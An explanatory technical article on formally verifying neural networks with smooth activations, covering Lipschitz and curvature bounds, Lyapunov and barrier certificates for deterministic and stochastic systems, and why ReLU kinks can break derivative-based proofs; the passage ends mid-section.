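# Formal verification of neural networks with smooth activations: derivatives, Lipschitz bounds and guarantees from samples

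## What is being proved about a network, and what do smoothness and Lipschitz constants measure?

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove that the network behaves as required on every input in a stated region, not just on a sample of test inputs. The region almost always contains infinitely many points, and a computer can evaluate only finitely many, so a proof needs some knowledge of how the network behaves between the points it evaluates. Calculus is one source of that knowledge. If we can bound how fast the output changes with the input, then the output's value at one point limits its values nearby. Bounds of this kind suit networks with smooth activation functions. Control engineers particularly need them because the properties they want to prove often contain derivatives of the network.

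Researchers have run a yearly contest for verification tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem instance as a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. The networks in the 2026 contest include traffic sign classifiers, systems that issue turn advisories to aircraft, and a controller for a simulated quadrotor.

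### The network and the property

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Starting from the input $a^0 = x$, layer $\ell$ computes

$$z^\ell = W^\ell a^{\ell-1} + b^\ell, \qquad a^\ell = \sigma(z^\ell).$$

The layer multiplies the previous vector by a matrix of weights $W^\ell$, adds a vector of biases $b^\ell$, and applies the same one-variable function $\sigma$, called the activation function, to each component. The last layer usually omits $\sigma$. Without activation functions, the network would be a single linear map, so all of its nonlinearity comes from $\sigma$. The most common choice, ReLU, is $\max(0, z)$, which has a kink at zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve with no kink. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification then treats them as fixed.

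Most verification problems then fit one form: show that

$$g(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in a region } X,$$

where $g$ is some expression built from the network. Take an image classifier $N$ that gives each class a score, and an image of class $y$. Let $X$ contain every image that differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel, and let $g(x)$ be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of class $y$. If $g$ is negative on all of $X$, no such change to the image can alter the classification. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the same problem with the sign reversed, as $h(x) > 0$. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, look for an upper bound on the maximum of a function over the region, which comes to the same thing, since a bound at or below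 zero proves the property.

### A million passed tests

A single input with $g(x) > 0$ is a counterexample and refutes the property for good. Inputs with $g(x) \le 0$ have no comparable force, however many there are. A network with one input and two tanh neurons is enough to see this:

$$g(x) = \tanh\big(k(x-c)+1\big) - \tanh\big(k(x-c)-1\big) - 1, \qquad k = 10^7.$$

Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1, we test $g$ at a million points spaced $10^{-6}$ apart, and $c$ lies halfway between two neighbouring test points. The test finds no violation, since $g$ is below $-0.999$ at every test point, but at $x = c$ it is about $+0.52$. The violation occupies an interval roughly $2 \times 10^{-7}$ wide, which a million uniformly random points would miss entirely about four times in five. Testing is harder with more inputs. With six, a million points make a grid of only ten values per input.

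Zhou and colleagues deliberately produced something close to such a spike. They trained 26 small networks on synthetic data to misclassify certain chosen points near the edge of the allowed region, while correctly classifying everything that a standard attack found. An attack here is a search that starts at a random input and follows the gradient towards a wrong answer, which makes it much more effective than random sampling. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that were missed by both an attack with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps and a second suite of attacks. In one network, the counterexamples lay on average $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ from the nearest correctly classified input, in a region that extended 0.5 in each direction. The experiment shows that a property can be false even when millions of search steps find no counterexample, though it does not show that ordinary training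 often produces such points.

The tanh example works only because it is steep, with a slope above nine million near $c$. If we knew beforehand that the slope of $g$ never exceeds 1, we could rule out the spike from the test values alone. The quantities defined below make such knowledge precise.

### Sound and complete

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a tool that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous system, while an incomplete one only fails to prove some true properties.

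Incompleteness usually comes from loose bounds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, notes that methods that enclose a network's outputs in conservative bounds can end in a "don't know" state. Suppose the largest value of $g$ on the region is $-0.1$, but the verifier can prove only that it is below $0.3$. The property is true and the bound is correct, but the verifier cannot decide whether the property holds.

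Smooth networks are at some disadvantage here. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so one can state its verification exactly as a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) and give it to a solver. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that smooth networks lack general complete formulations of this kind. Complete methods for smooth networks do exist, but they split the region into ever smaller parts.

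Soundness on paper is also not soundness in code. Zhou and colleagues ran their planted instances through four well-established verifiers and caught three of them claiming proofs of false properties. Two of the three, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, relied on a shared library that silently assumed two settings of an averaging layer to be equal; its developers have since fixed the error. The third, the 2023 version of Marabou, "proved" all ten false properties of one tanh network, for reasons still unknown. The competition's scoring reflects how seriously the field takes such errors: 10 points for a correct answer and minus 150 for an incorrect one, so that one mistake cancels fifteen successes. In the main track of 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for the winner, α,β-CROWN, against 3,164 solved instances, and 94 for NeuralSAT against 2,637. (The count of incorrect results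 includes cases in which a tool announced a counterexample but failed to supply it.)

Most proofs also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this difference to make every sound verifier its authors know of give wrong results. Such a proof is therefore a theorem about an idealised function, and applying it to the deployed program requires a separate argument that the program stays close enough to that function.

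### Gradient, Jacobian and Hessian

For a function with one output and $n$ inputs, the gradient is the vector of the $n$ first partial derivatives. It points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. A function with $m$ outputs has $m$ gradients, which form the rows of an $m \times n$ matrix called the Jacobian. The Hessian of a single output is the $n \times n$ matrix of its second partial derivatives. It describes how the gradient changes as the input moves, which is how the graph of the function bends.

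These objects need not exist everywhere, so functions are classed by how many continuous derivatives they have. A function is of class $C^0$ if it is continuous, $C^1$ if its first derivatives also exist and are continuous, and $C^2$ if the same holds for its second derivatives. A network has the same class as its activation function, unless non-smooth terms happen to cancel. Networks in the same system can have different smoothness requirements. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) jointly trains one network to steer a system and another to certify that the steering works. It requires three continuous derivatives of the certifying network but only continuity of the steering network.

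### Lipschitz constants

A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of a function $\varphi$ on a region if, for any two inputs $u$ and $v$ there,

$$\|\varphi(u) - \varphi(v)\| \le L\,\|u - v\|.$$

If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. Some writers, including Wei and colleagues, reserve the term for the smallest such $L$. A verifier can use any valid $L$, but a needlessly large one makes its bounds loose.

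For a differentiable function with one output, on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the smallest $L$ is the largest length of the gradient in that region (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). The definition of a Lipschitz constant doesn't mention derivatives, so a function with kinks, such as ReLU, can have one too.

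A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds only within a stated region and can be much smaller. The global constant of tanh is 1, because its slope is 1 at zero, but between 2 and 3 the curve is nearly flat and a local constant of 0.071 suffices. Some functions have only local constants. Luo and colleagues note that this is usually true of the standard attention layer in large language models, whose sensitivity grows with the size of its input.

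A function's Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm used to measure distance. Suppose a function adds up 100 inputs, and every input rises by 0.01, so the sum rises by 1. If distance is the largest change in any single input, the input vector moved by 0.01 and the constant is 100. In Euclidean distance, it moved by 0.1 and the constant is 10. If distance is the total of all the changes, it moved by 1 and the constant is 1. A Lipschitz constant quoted without its norm is therefore close to meaningless, and combining a constant for one norm with distances in another can make a proof unsound.

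The same definition applies to the gradient, whose Lipschitz constant limits how fast the slope can change. For a $C^2$ function on a convex region, this is the same as an upper bound on the spectral norm of the Hessian (the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector), so it is called a curvature bound. A Lipschitz constant of the Hessian limits how fast the curvature can change.

### What the activation function contributes

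A single neuron, $\varphi(x) = v\,\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ with output weight $v$ and input weights $w$, shows how the activation function $\sigma$ affects all three quantities. Its gradient is $v\,\sigma'(w \cdot x + b)\,w$ and its Hessian is $v\,\sigma''(w \cdot x + b)\,w w^\top$. In Euclidean distance, $|v|\,\|w\|\,\sup|\sigma'|$ is therefore a Lipschitz constant, $|v|\,\|w\|^2\,\sup|\sigma''|$ bounds the curvature, and $|v|\,\|w\|^3\,\sup|\sigma'''|$ is a Hessian Lipschitz constant. The calculation is more complicated for deep networks, but it still combines the weights with bounds on the derivatives of $\sigma$. Entesari and Fazlyab, for instance, assume that $\sigma$, $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ have Lipschitz constants, which for a smooth function means that its first three derivatives are bounded.

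| Activation | Formula | Continuous derivatives | Largest absolute first derivative | Largest absolute second derivative | Largest absolute third derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | none (kink at 0) | 1, undefined at 0 | 0, undefined at 0 | 0, undefined at 0 |
| ELU (α = 1) | x for x > 0; eˣ − 1 for x ≤ 0 | one | 1 | approaches 1, jumps at 0 | approaches 1, undefined at 0 |
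| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | all orders | 1 | 0.25 | √3/18 ≈ 0.096 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | all orders | 0.25 | √3/18 ≈ 0.096 | 0.125 |
| Tanh | tanh(x) | all orders | 1 | 4√3/9 ≈ 0.770 | 2 |

The entries in the three smooth rows all follow from the sigmoid $S$. The derivative of softplus is $S$, so the softplus entries are the sigmoid's moved one place to the right. The sigmoid's derivative is $S(1-S)$, which *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) rewrites as $\tfrac14 - (\tfrac12 - S)^2$ to show that the maximum is 1/4, at $S = \tfrac12$. For the next derivative, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) locates the extremes at $S = (3 \pm \sqrt3)/6$, where the absolute value is $\sqrt3/18$. The tanh entries follow from the identity $\tanh(x) = 2S(2x) - 1$, which multiplies the three sigmoid values by 4, 8 and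 16.

That identity also shows that the table doesn't rank the activations, because the constants are meaningful only together with the weights. The sigmoid's constants are much smaller than those of tanh, but one can rewrite any tanh network as a sigmoid network with larger weights and adjusted biases that computes the same function, with the same true slope and curvature.

ELU is not smooth at zero, although it looks smooth on a plot. It equals $\alpha(e^x - 1)$ for negative $x$, so its slope is $\alpha$ just left of zero and 1 to the right. The first derivative is continuous only if $\alpha = 1$, and even then the second derivative jumps from 1 to 0. An ELU network with $\alpha = 1$ can therefore work where a condition contains the gradient but fail where it contains the Hessian.

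Published constants are sometimes wrong. Luo and colleagues report that earlier work gave the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, when it is 1/4. Overstating the constant keeps the bounds sound but can loosen them by a factor of four at every layer. Understating a constant is worse because it can make the bounds unsound. Storing $\sqrt3/18 = 0.09622\ldots$ as 0.096 understates it, so a careful implementation rounds such values up.

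### Certificate functions

In control engineering, the properties to prove concern how a system moves over time. The system's state $x$ might be the angle and speed of a pendulum, and a rule $\dot x = f(x)$ gives the state's rate of change. The claim to prove covers the system's whole future, for example that the pendulum comes to rest or that a vehicle never hits a wall. A certificate function turns such a claim into inequalities that one can check state by state, without simulating any trajectory.

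A Lyapunov function certifies stability, and Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, suggest thinking of it as a generalised energy. It is a function $V$ that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along the motion of the system. If the energy keeps falling until it reaches zero, the system must settle at the target. For example, suppose the state is a single number $x$ with $\dot x = -x + x^3$. We can try $V(x) = x^2$, which by the chain rule changes at the rate $2x(-x + x^3) = -2x^2(1 - x^2)$. This is negative for every nonzero $x$ strictly between $-1$ and 1, so every start in that range leads to 0. At $x = 2$ the rate is $+24$, so the certificate fails, and from there $x$ does grow without bound. Under persistent disturbances a system may never settle exactly, so Wei and colleagues require $V$ to decrease only outside a small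 ball around the target. This guarantees only that the system ends up near the target.

A barrier function certifies safety. In the sign convention of Dawson and colleagues, it is a function $h$ that is at most zero on a set containing all the starting states and positive on every unsafe state. It must also satisfy $\dot h \le -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. On the edge of the set $h$ is zero, so it cannot increase there and the system cannot leave the set. For the same one-number system, suppose the starting states have $|x| \le 0.5$ and the unsafe states have $|x| \ge 0.9$. The function $h(x) = x^2 - 0.64$ is zero at $|x| = 0.8$. There $h$ changes at the rate $-0.46$, and with $\alpha(h) = h$ the full condition holds at every state with $|x| \le 0.9$. A third kind of certificate, the contraction metric, shows that neighbouring trajectories converge.

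When a system's state is a single number, a person can guess $V$ and $h$. For realistic systems that takes a good deal of luck, so researchers now train a neural network to serve as $V$ or $h$. Training enforces the inequalities only at sampled states, so a formal proof is still needed. That proof must cover more than a tiny neighbourhood of one image. In one group of certificate problems in the 2026 competition, the region is the whole bounded state space, in two to six dimensions. The expression $g$ also changes. For a Lyapunov function it is $\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x)$, which contains the gradient of the network and not just its output.

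## Which conditions need the first or second derivative of a network?

The decrease condition for a Lyapunov function contains the gradient of a network, and some certificate conditions contain its Hessian too. Papers on neural certificates often ask for a network with two derivatives, but they do so for three different reasons:

- The condition itself contains a Hessian, as happens when random noise acts on the system.
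- The condition contains only the gradient, but the proof rests on finitely many checked points, so we need to know how fast the gradient can change between them.
- A bound on the curvature gives a tighter estimate of a function near a checked point, so the proof needs fewer points.

A kink in the network can make a proof wrong if the condition contains a Hessian or if the proof relies on gradients at sampled points. If curvature only tightens an estimate, the proof is still valid without it but takes more computation.

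### Motion without noise

Suppose the state obeys $\dot x = f(x)$ and $B$ is a differentiable function of the state. In a short time $\Delta t$ the state moves by about $f(x)\,\Delta t$, so $B$ changes by about $\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x)\,\Delta t$. Dividing by $\Delta t$ and letting it shrink gives the chain rule:

$$\frac{d}{dt} B(x(t)) = \nabla B(x) \cdot f(x).$$

The right-hand side is the Lie derivative of $B$ along $f$. It depends only on the current state, not on the rest of the trajectory.

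A system with a controller has the form $\dot x = f(x) + G(x)u$, where $u$ is an input such as a steering angle or a thrust. Tayal, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment*, call $h$ a control barrier function for such a system if at every state some permitted $u$ achieves

$$\nabla h \cdot f + \nabla h \cdot G u + \kappa(h) \ge 0,$$

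where $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0) = 0$. (Here the safe states have $h \ge 0$, the reverse of the sign convention of Dawson and colleagues.) If the input has no limits, the condition can fail only where $\nabla h \cdot G = 0$, because elsewhere a large enough input produces any rate of change we like. There is no second derivative anywhere in the condition.

The chain rule requires $B$ to be differentiable at every state the system visits. A ReLU network isn't differentiable at its kinks, and *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that this invalidates the traditional checks. But $B$ still has a rate of change at a kink, determined by the slope on the side towards which the state moves. For example, take $B(x) = \max(0, x)$ and a system at $x = 0$. In time $\Delta t$ the state moves by about $f(0)\,\Delta t$, so $B$ rises by that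 amount if $f(0)$ is positive and stays at zero if $f(0)$ is negative. The 2023 paper uses this kind of reasoning to derive exact safety conditions, with a version of Nagumo's theorem (a classical result on when trajectories stay inside a set) that allows sets with corners.

### Motion with noise

Wind gusts and thermal fluctuations push real systems about at random. Engineers often model this with a stochastic differential equation,

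$$dx = f(x)\,dt + \sigma(x)\,dW.$$

The drift $f$ has the same role as before. $W$ is a Brownian motion with several independent components, and $\sigma(x)$ is now a matrix, not an activation function, that sets how strongly each component affects each part of the state. Over a short time $\Delta t$, each component of $W$ changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance $\Delta t$. The typical size of this change is therefore $\sqrt{\Delta t}$, which is much larger than $\Delta t$. For example, if $\Delta t$ is 0.0001, the typical change is 0.01.

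The Hessian enters because of this difference in size. To second order, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\Delta B \approx \nabla B \cdot \Delta x + \tfrac12\, \Delta x^\top \nabla^2 B\, \Delta x, \qquad \Delta x \approx f\,\Delta t + \sigma\,\Delta W.$$

Without noise, the second-order term is proportional to $\Delta t^2$ and vanishes in the limit. With noise, it contains $\tfrac12\,\Delta W^\top A\,\Delta W$, where $A = \sigma^\top \nabla^2 B\, \sigma$, and this is of the same order as the drift. Written out, it is half the sum of $A_{ij}\,\Delta W_i\,\Delta W_j$ over all $i$ and $j$. The products with $i \ne j$ average to zero because the components are independent, while each $\Delta W_i^2$ averages to $\Delta t$. The expected value is therefore $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(A)\,\Delta t$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Over many short steps the random deviations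 from this value average out, and the higher-order terms vanish. The result is Itô's formula:

$$dB = \Big(\nabla B \cdot f + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\sigma^\top \nabla^2 B\,\sigma\big)\Big)dt + \nabla B^\top \sigma\,dW.$$

The expression in the large brackets is the expected rate of change of $B$. We write it $\mathcal{L}B$, and the operator $\mathcal{L}$ is the infinitesimal generator of the process. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, define the generator as a limit,

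$$\mathcal{L}B(x) = \lim_{\Delta t \to 0^+} \frac{\mathbb{E}[B(x_{\Delta t}) \mid x_0 = x] - B(x)}{\Delta t},$$

and then give the bracketed formula for functions with two continuous derivatives. A certificate for a noisy system generally has the same shape as one for a deterministic system, with $\mathcal{L}B$ in place of the Lie derivative.

The extra term can reverse a verdict. Take the one-number system $\dot x = -x + x^3$ from the previous section, with the Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^2$, and add noise of constant strength 0.2. The second derivative of $V$ is 2, so

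$$\mathcal{L}V = -2x^2(1 - x^2) + 0.04.$$

At $x = 0.1$ the Lie derivative is about $-0.02$, but $\mathcal{L}V$ is about $+0.02$. The expected value of $V$ now decreases only where $|x|$ is between roughly 0.14 and 0.99. Closer to the target, the noise increases the expected value of $V$ faster than the drift reduces it.

Noise can also stabilise a system. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) discusses $dx = ax\,dt + sx\,dW$, which grows exponentially if $a$ is positive and $s = 0$. If $s$ exceeds $\sqrt{2a}$, almost every path converges to zero. For $a = 0.4$ and $s = 1$, the function $V(x) = x^{0.1}$ on positive $x$ has Lie derivative $+0.04\,x^{0.1}$, so a deterministic check would reject it. But $V$ is concave, which makes the second-order term $-0.045\,x^{0.1}$ and gives $\mathcal{L}V = -0.005\,x^{0.1}$, which is negative. A verifier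 that ignores the Hessian can therefore wrongly reject a function as well as wrongly accept one.

The trace term also depends on the mixed second derivatives. If a single noise source pushes $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally, with strength 1, and $B = x_1 x_2$, then $\partial^2 B/\partial x_1^2$ and $\partial^2 B/\partial x_2^2$ are both zero, but the trace term equals 1. The generator formula in Neustroev and colleagues' paper omits the mixed derivatives. It is correct for their two test systems, where each noise source acts on a single coordinate, but not in general.

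### From the generator to a probability

Dynkin's formula connects the generator, which describes an instant, with what happens over a stretch of time. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Quantitative Verification of Finite-Time Constrained Occupation Measures for Continuous-time Stochastic Systems*, state it for a bounded stopping time $\tau$, meaning a moment that one can recognise from the past alone, such as the first entry into a set or a fixed deadline, whichever comes first:

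$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_\tau)] = B(x_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^\tau \mathcal{L}B(x_s)\,ds\right].$$

It follows from Itô's formula by adding up the changes in $B$ and taking expectations. The $dW$ part drops out because it has mean zero. $B$ must have two continuous derivatives and must either vanish outside a bounded set or not grow too fast.

A certificate $V$ can bound the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state. Suppose $V$ is never negative, is at most $\alpha$ at the starting state and at least $\beta$ on every unsafe state, and satisfies $\mathcal{L}V \le 0$. Let $\tau$ be the time when the process first reaches an unsafe state, or a deadline if that comes sooner. Dynkin's formula gives $\mathbb{E}[V(x_\tau)] \le \alpha$. If $p$ is the probability that the process reaches an unsafe state by the deadline, then $\mathbb{E}[V(x_\tau)]$ is at least $p\beta$, so $p \le \alpha/\beta$.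 With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 20$, the system avoids the unsafe states with probability at least 95%, whatever the deadline.

Neustroev and colleagues prove a stronger theorem of this type, which also guarantees that the system reaches a target and probably stays there. Their certificate must be twice continuously differentiable in the state, so they build it from smooth activations such as tanh and softplus. The Hessian also makes verification harder. They report that their bounds on $\mathcal{L}V$ were much looser than those on $V$, so the verifier often had to split the region into smaller cells.

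### Brownian motion and a kink

A simple example shows what goes wrong if we use a ReLU and ignore the point where its second derivative doesn't exist. Let the state be a standard Brownian motion started at 0, so that $f = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and let $B(x) = \max(0, x)$.

For every $x$ other than 0, the second derivative of $B$ is zero. There is no drift, so the formula gives $\mathcal{L}B = 0$ wherever it applies. Putting this into Dynkin's formula would mean that the expected value of $B$ stays at its starting value of 0 for ever. But $B$ is never negative and the state is positive half the time, so that cannot be right. At time $t$ the state is normally distributed with variance $t$, and therefore

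$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, W_t)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sqrt{2\pi t}}\, e^{-x^2/2t}\,dx = \sqrt{\frac{t}{2\pi}}.$$

This is about 0.4 at $t = 1$ and about 4 at $t = 100$.

Using the same function as a safety certificate gives a badly wrong answer. If every state with $x \ge 1$ is unsafe, then $B$ is 0 at the start and at least 1 on the unsafe states, and it appears to satisfy $\mathcal{L}B \le 0$. The bound $\alpha/\beta$ on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state would then be zero. Brownian motion actually reaches 1 within one unit of time with probability about 32%, and it is certain to reach it eventually.

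Tanaka's formula supplies the missing term. Björk (2015), in *The Pedestrian's Guide to Local Time*, derives it for $|x|$, and Zhang, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Neural Control Barrier Functions*, also state the version for $\max(0, x)$. For a Brownian motion started at 0 it reads

$$\max(0, W_t) = \int_0^t \mathbf{1}(W_s > 0)\,dW_s + \tfrac12 L_t,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(W_s > 0)$ is 1 when $W_s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. $L_t$ is the local time at 0: the time the process has spent within $\varepsilon$ of 0, divided by $2\varepsilon$, in the limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Björk shows that its expected value is the integral over time of the probability density at 0. Here that is the integral of $1/\sqrt{2\pi s}$ from 0 to $t$, which equals $\sqrt{2t/\pi}$. Half of it is $\sqrt{t/2\pi}$, exactly the growth that the naive check missed.

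The point $x = 0$ matters even though the process spends a total time of zero there. To see why, we can replace ReLU with the softplus $\log(1 + e^{kx})/k$, which approaches ReLU as $k$ grows. Its second derivative is a bump around 0 with height $k/4$, width of order $1/k$, and area 1 for every $k$. For any finite $k$, the generator includes this bump and Dynkin's formula gives the right answer. In the limit, the whole area is concentrated at $x = 0$, where the ordinary second derivative doesn't exist. *Exercices sur les temps locaux de semi-martingales continues et les excursions browniennes* (2016) extends Itô's formula to functions whose second derivative is a measure, which can assign a finite amount to a single point.

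The limit that defines the generator also fails at the kink. Starting from 0, the expected change in $B$ divided by the elapsed time $t$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi t}$, which grows without bound as $t$ shrinks. This happens because Brownian motion moves a distance of order $\sqrt{\Delta t}$ in time $\Delta t$. A deterministic system moves only a distance of order $\Delta t$ past the kink, so the rate of change stays finite and the same kink was manageable without noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore need a separate argument for ReLU networks, based on Tanaka's formula.

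Some tests outside control theory fail at kinks for a similar reason. Engineers train networks to solve differential equations and judge them by the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. If the equation is $-u'' = 1$, a ReLU network has a residual of size 1 wherever its second derivative exists, whatever its weights, because that derivative is 0. The Hessian test for convexity also fails at kinks. A function with two continuous derivatives is convex on a convex region exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue there. The function $-|x|$ passes this test everywhere except at 0, but it isn't convex.

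### Between the checked points

Suppose the condition contains only the gradient, and we check it at a grid of points. A Lipschitz constant of $B$ limits how much $B$ can change between those points, but not how much its gradient can change. Tayal and colleagues make this point about an earlier method for discrete-time systems, which needed only a Lipschitz bound on the network. That bound is not enough in continuous time, because safety then also depends on the Lie derivative.

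An example with two ReLU neurons shows the gap. Let the system be $\dot x = 1$ and require $B$ to decrease along the motion. The Lie derivative is then just the slope $B'(x)$, which must be negative everywhere. Consider

$$B(x) = -x + 2\max(0, x - a) - 2\max(0, x - b), \qquad a < b.$$

The slope is $-1$ to the left of $a$, $+1$ between $a$ and $b$, and $-1$ to the right of $b$. If we check the slope at points 0.01 apart, and $a$ lies 0.0001 after one point and $b$ lies 0.0001 before the next, every check finds a slope of $-1$, well below zero. Yet $B$ increases over 98% of the gap between those two points. With two more neurons in each of the other gaps, $B$ would rise overall across the region while every checked slope stayed at $-1$.

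The spike in the previous section depended on very large weights, and a slope limit of 1 would have ruled it out. Here the largest weight is 2 and the smallest Lipschitz constant of $B$ is 1. A finer grid would expose this network, but we can move $a$ and $b$ closer together to fit between the points of any grid, so no spacing is safe for all ReLU networks with these weights.

If we replace both ReLUs with softplus and keep the same weights, the slope never rises above about $-0.995$, so the violation disappears. We can also rule it out with a single check. The second derivative of softplus is at most 0.25, which limits the curvature of this $B$ to 0.5, so a slope of $-0.995$ at one point guarantees a negative slope for almost 2 units in both directions, about 200 times the grid spacing. Recreating the violation with softplus would require very large input weights, which would raise the curvature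 bound and require a finer grid.

In general the Lie derivative is the product of $\nabla B$ and $f$, so a proof from samples needs bounds on the size and the rate of change of both. For the network, this means bounding its gradient and its curvature. The second derivative need not exist at every point, as long as the gradient has a Lipschitz constant. An ELU network with $\alpha = 1$ meets this condition on any bounded region.

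Each derivative in the condition raises the requirement by one order:

| Type of condition | Highest derivative of the network in it | What a check from samples must also bound |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the network's output | none | slope |
| Lyapunov or barrier condition for an ordinary differential equation | gradient | curvature |
| The same for a stochastic differential equation | Hessian | rate of change of the Hessian |

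This is why Tayal and colleagues, in their work on stochastic neural barrier functions, bound how fast the network, its Jacobian and its Hessian can change.

### When curvature only sharpens a bound

For a limit on the output, a Lipschitz constant alone gives a valid proof. Suppose we need $g(x) \le 0$, and at a checked point $g$ is $-0.1$ with a slope of 0.2. If all we know about the rest of the region is that the slope never exceeds 2, the check covers a radius of $0.1/2 = 0.05$. If we also know that the curvature never exceeds 4, Taylor's theorem gives

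$$g \le -0.1 + 0.2r + 2r^2$$

at distance $r$, and this stays below zero up to about $r = 0.18$. The radius is more than three times larger because the slope at the checked point happens to be small. The Taylor bounds of Entesari and Fazlyab use derivative information in this way. A ReLU network has no curvature bound across its kinks, but it can still use the smaller radius.

### When fewer derivatives are enough

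Deterministic Lyapunov and barrier conditions contain only the first derivative of the network. A proof of these conditions needs a bound on the second derivative only if it checks the gradient at sample points and extends the result to the points between them. A method that checks each linear piece of a ReLU network, and the places where the pieces meet, doesn't sample and so doesn't need this bound. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for ReLU barrier certificates and an algorithm that can prove a certificate valid or refute it.

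If time advances in steps, the condition may contain no derivatives at all. Xue and colleagues review one such condition for noisy discrete-time systems. It asks that, at every safe state $x$,

$$\alpha v(x) + \beta \le \mathbb{E}[v(\text{next state})],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen constants. Together with upper limits on $v$, this bounds the probability that the system stays safe. It compares only values of $v$, so $v$ can be a ReLU network or even have jumps.

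We can't avoid derivatives by simply replacing a continuous-time system with a discrete one, because the two behave differently. Neustroev and colleagues compare $dx = -\tfrac12 x\,dt + dW$ with its discrete counterpart with a time step of one, in which each step halves the state and then adds random noise. After four units of time, the average state is 13.5% of its starting value in the continuous system and 6.25% in the discrete one. A certificate for the discrete system therefore applies to the continuous one only if a separate argument bounds the difference between them.

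## Can a ReLU network be used where derivatives are needed?

ReLU networks remain popular for certificate functions despite their kinks. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* focuses on them because they are widely used in safe-control research and converge quickly in training. Unlike smooth networks, they are linear on each piece of their input space, so a verifier can compute the gradient there exactly. Without noise, this reduces a barrier condition to a finite, though possibly very long, list of checks. With noise, the kinks add another term to the condition.

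### Regions and activation patterns

A ReLU neuron is on where its input is positive and off where its input is negative. If we fix which neurons are on (the activation pattern), every layer becomes a linear map plus a constant, and so does the whole network:

$$b(x) = \bar w^\top x + \bar r.$$

The inputs that produce a given pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The gradient is $\bar w$ everywhere inside the region, but it usually doesn't exist on the sides, where some neuron's input is zero.

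For example, $b(x) = 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$ is a network with four ReLU neurons, since $|z| = \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z)$. Its regions are the four quadrants of the plane, with gradients $(\pm1, \pm1)$. The set where $b \ge 0$ is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin.

A network with $N$ neurons has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, but a barrier proof needs to cover only the regions that meet the edge of the safe set, where $b = 0$. In one two-dimensional test in *Exact Verification*, a network with 1,024 neurons had 548 such regions.

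### Why a step function is not a derivative

Training software treats the derivative of ReLU as a step function that is 0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive inputs, and a fixed value, usually 0, at zero, where ReLU has no derivative. This can give the wrong slope even for a function with no kink. For example, the function $x$ has slope 1 everywhere and can be written as $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$. Differentiating that expression at $x = 0$ with the step function gives a slope of 0 if the fixed value is 0, and 2 if it is 1.

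Training tolerates an error at a single point, but a proof may not. *Exact Verification* shows this with the diamond and the system

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 5x_2,$$

where the input $u$ has no limits. Wherever the gradient exists, its first component is $1$ or $-1$, so $u$ affects $b$ and a suitable $u$ can stop $b$ from falling. The usual test therefore finds no problem. But $u$ doesn't appear in the equation for $x_2$. If the state starts at $(0, 0.5)$, then $x_2$ rises until the state leaves the diamond, whatever the controller does.

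The problem occurs at the top corner, $(0,1)$. Keeping $b$ from falling requires $u$ to be at most about $-5$ just to the right of the corner and at least about $5$ just to the left. At the corner itself, the velocity is $(u, 5)$, so $b$ falls at the rate $|u| + 5$.

With the four-neuron network, the step function happens to give the gradient $(0,-1)$ at the corner, so a check of that exact point would find the violation. We can hide it by writing the same diamond with different neurons:

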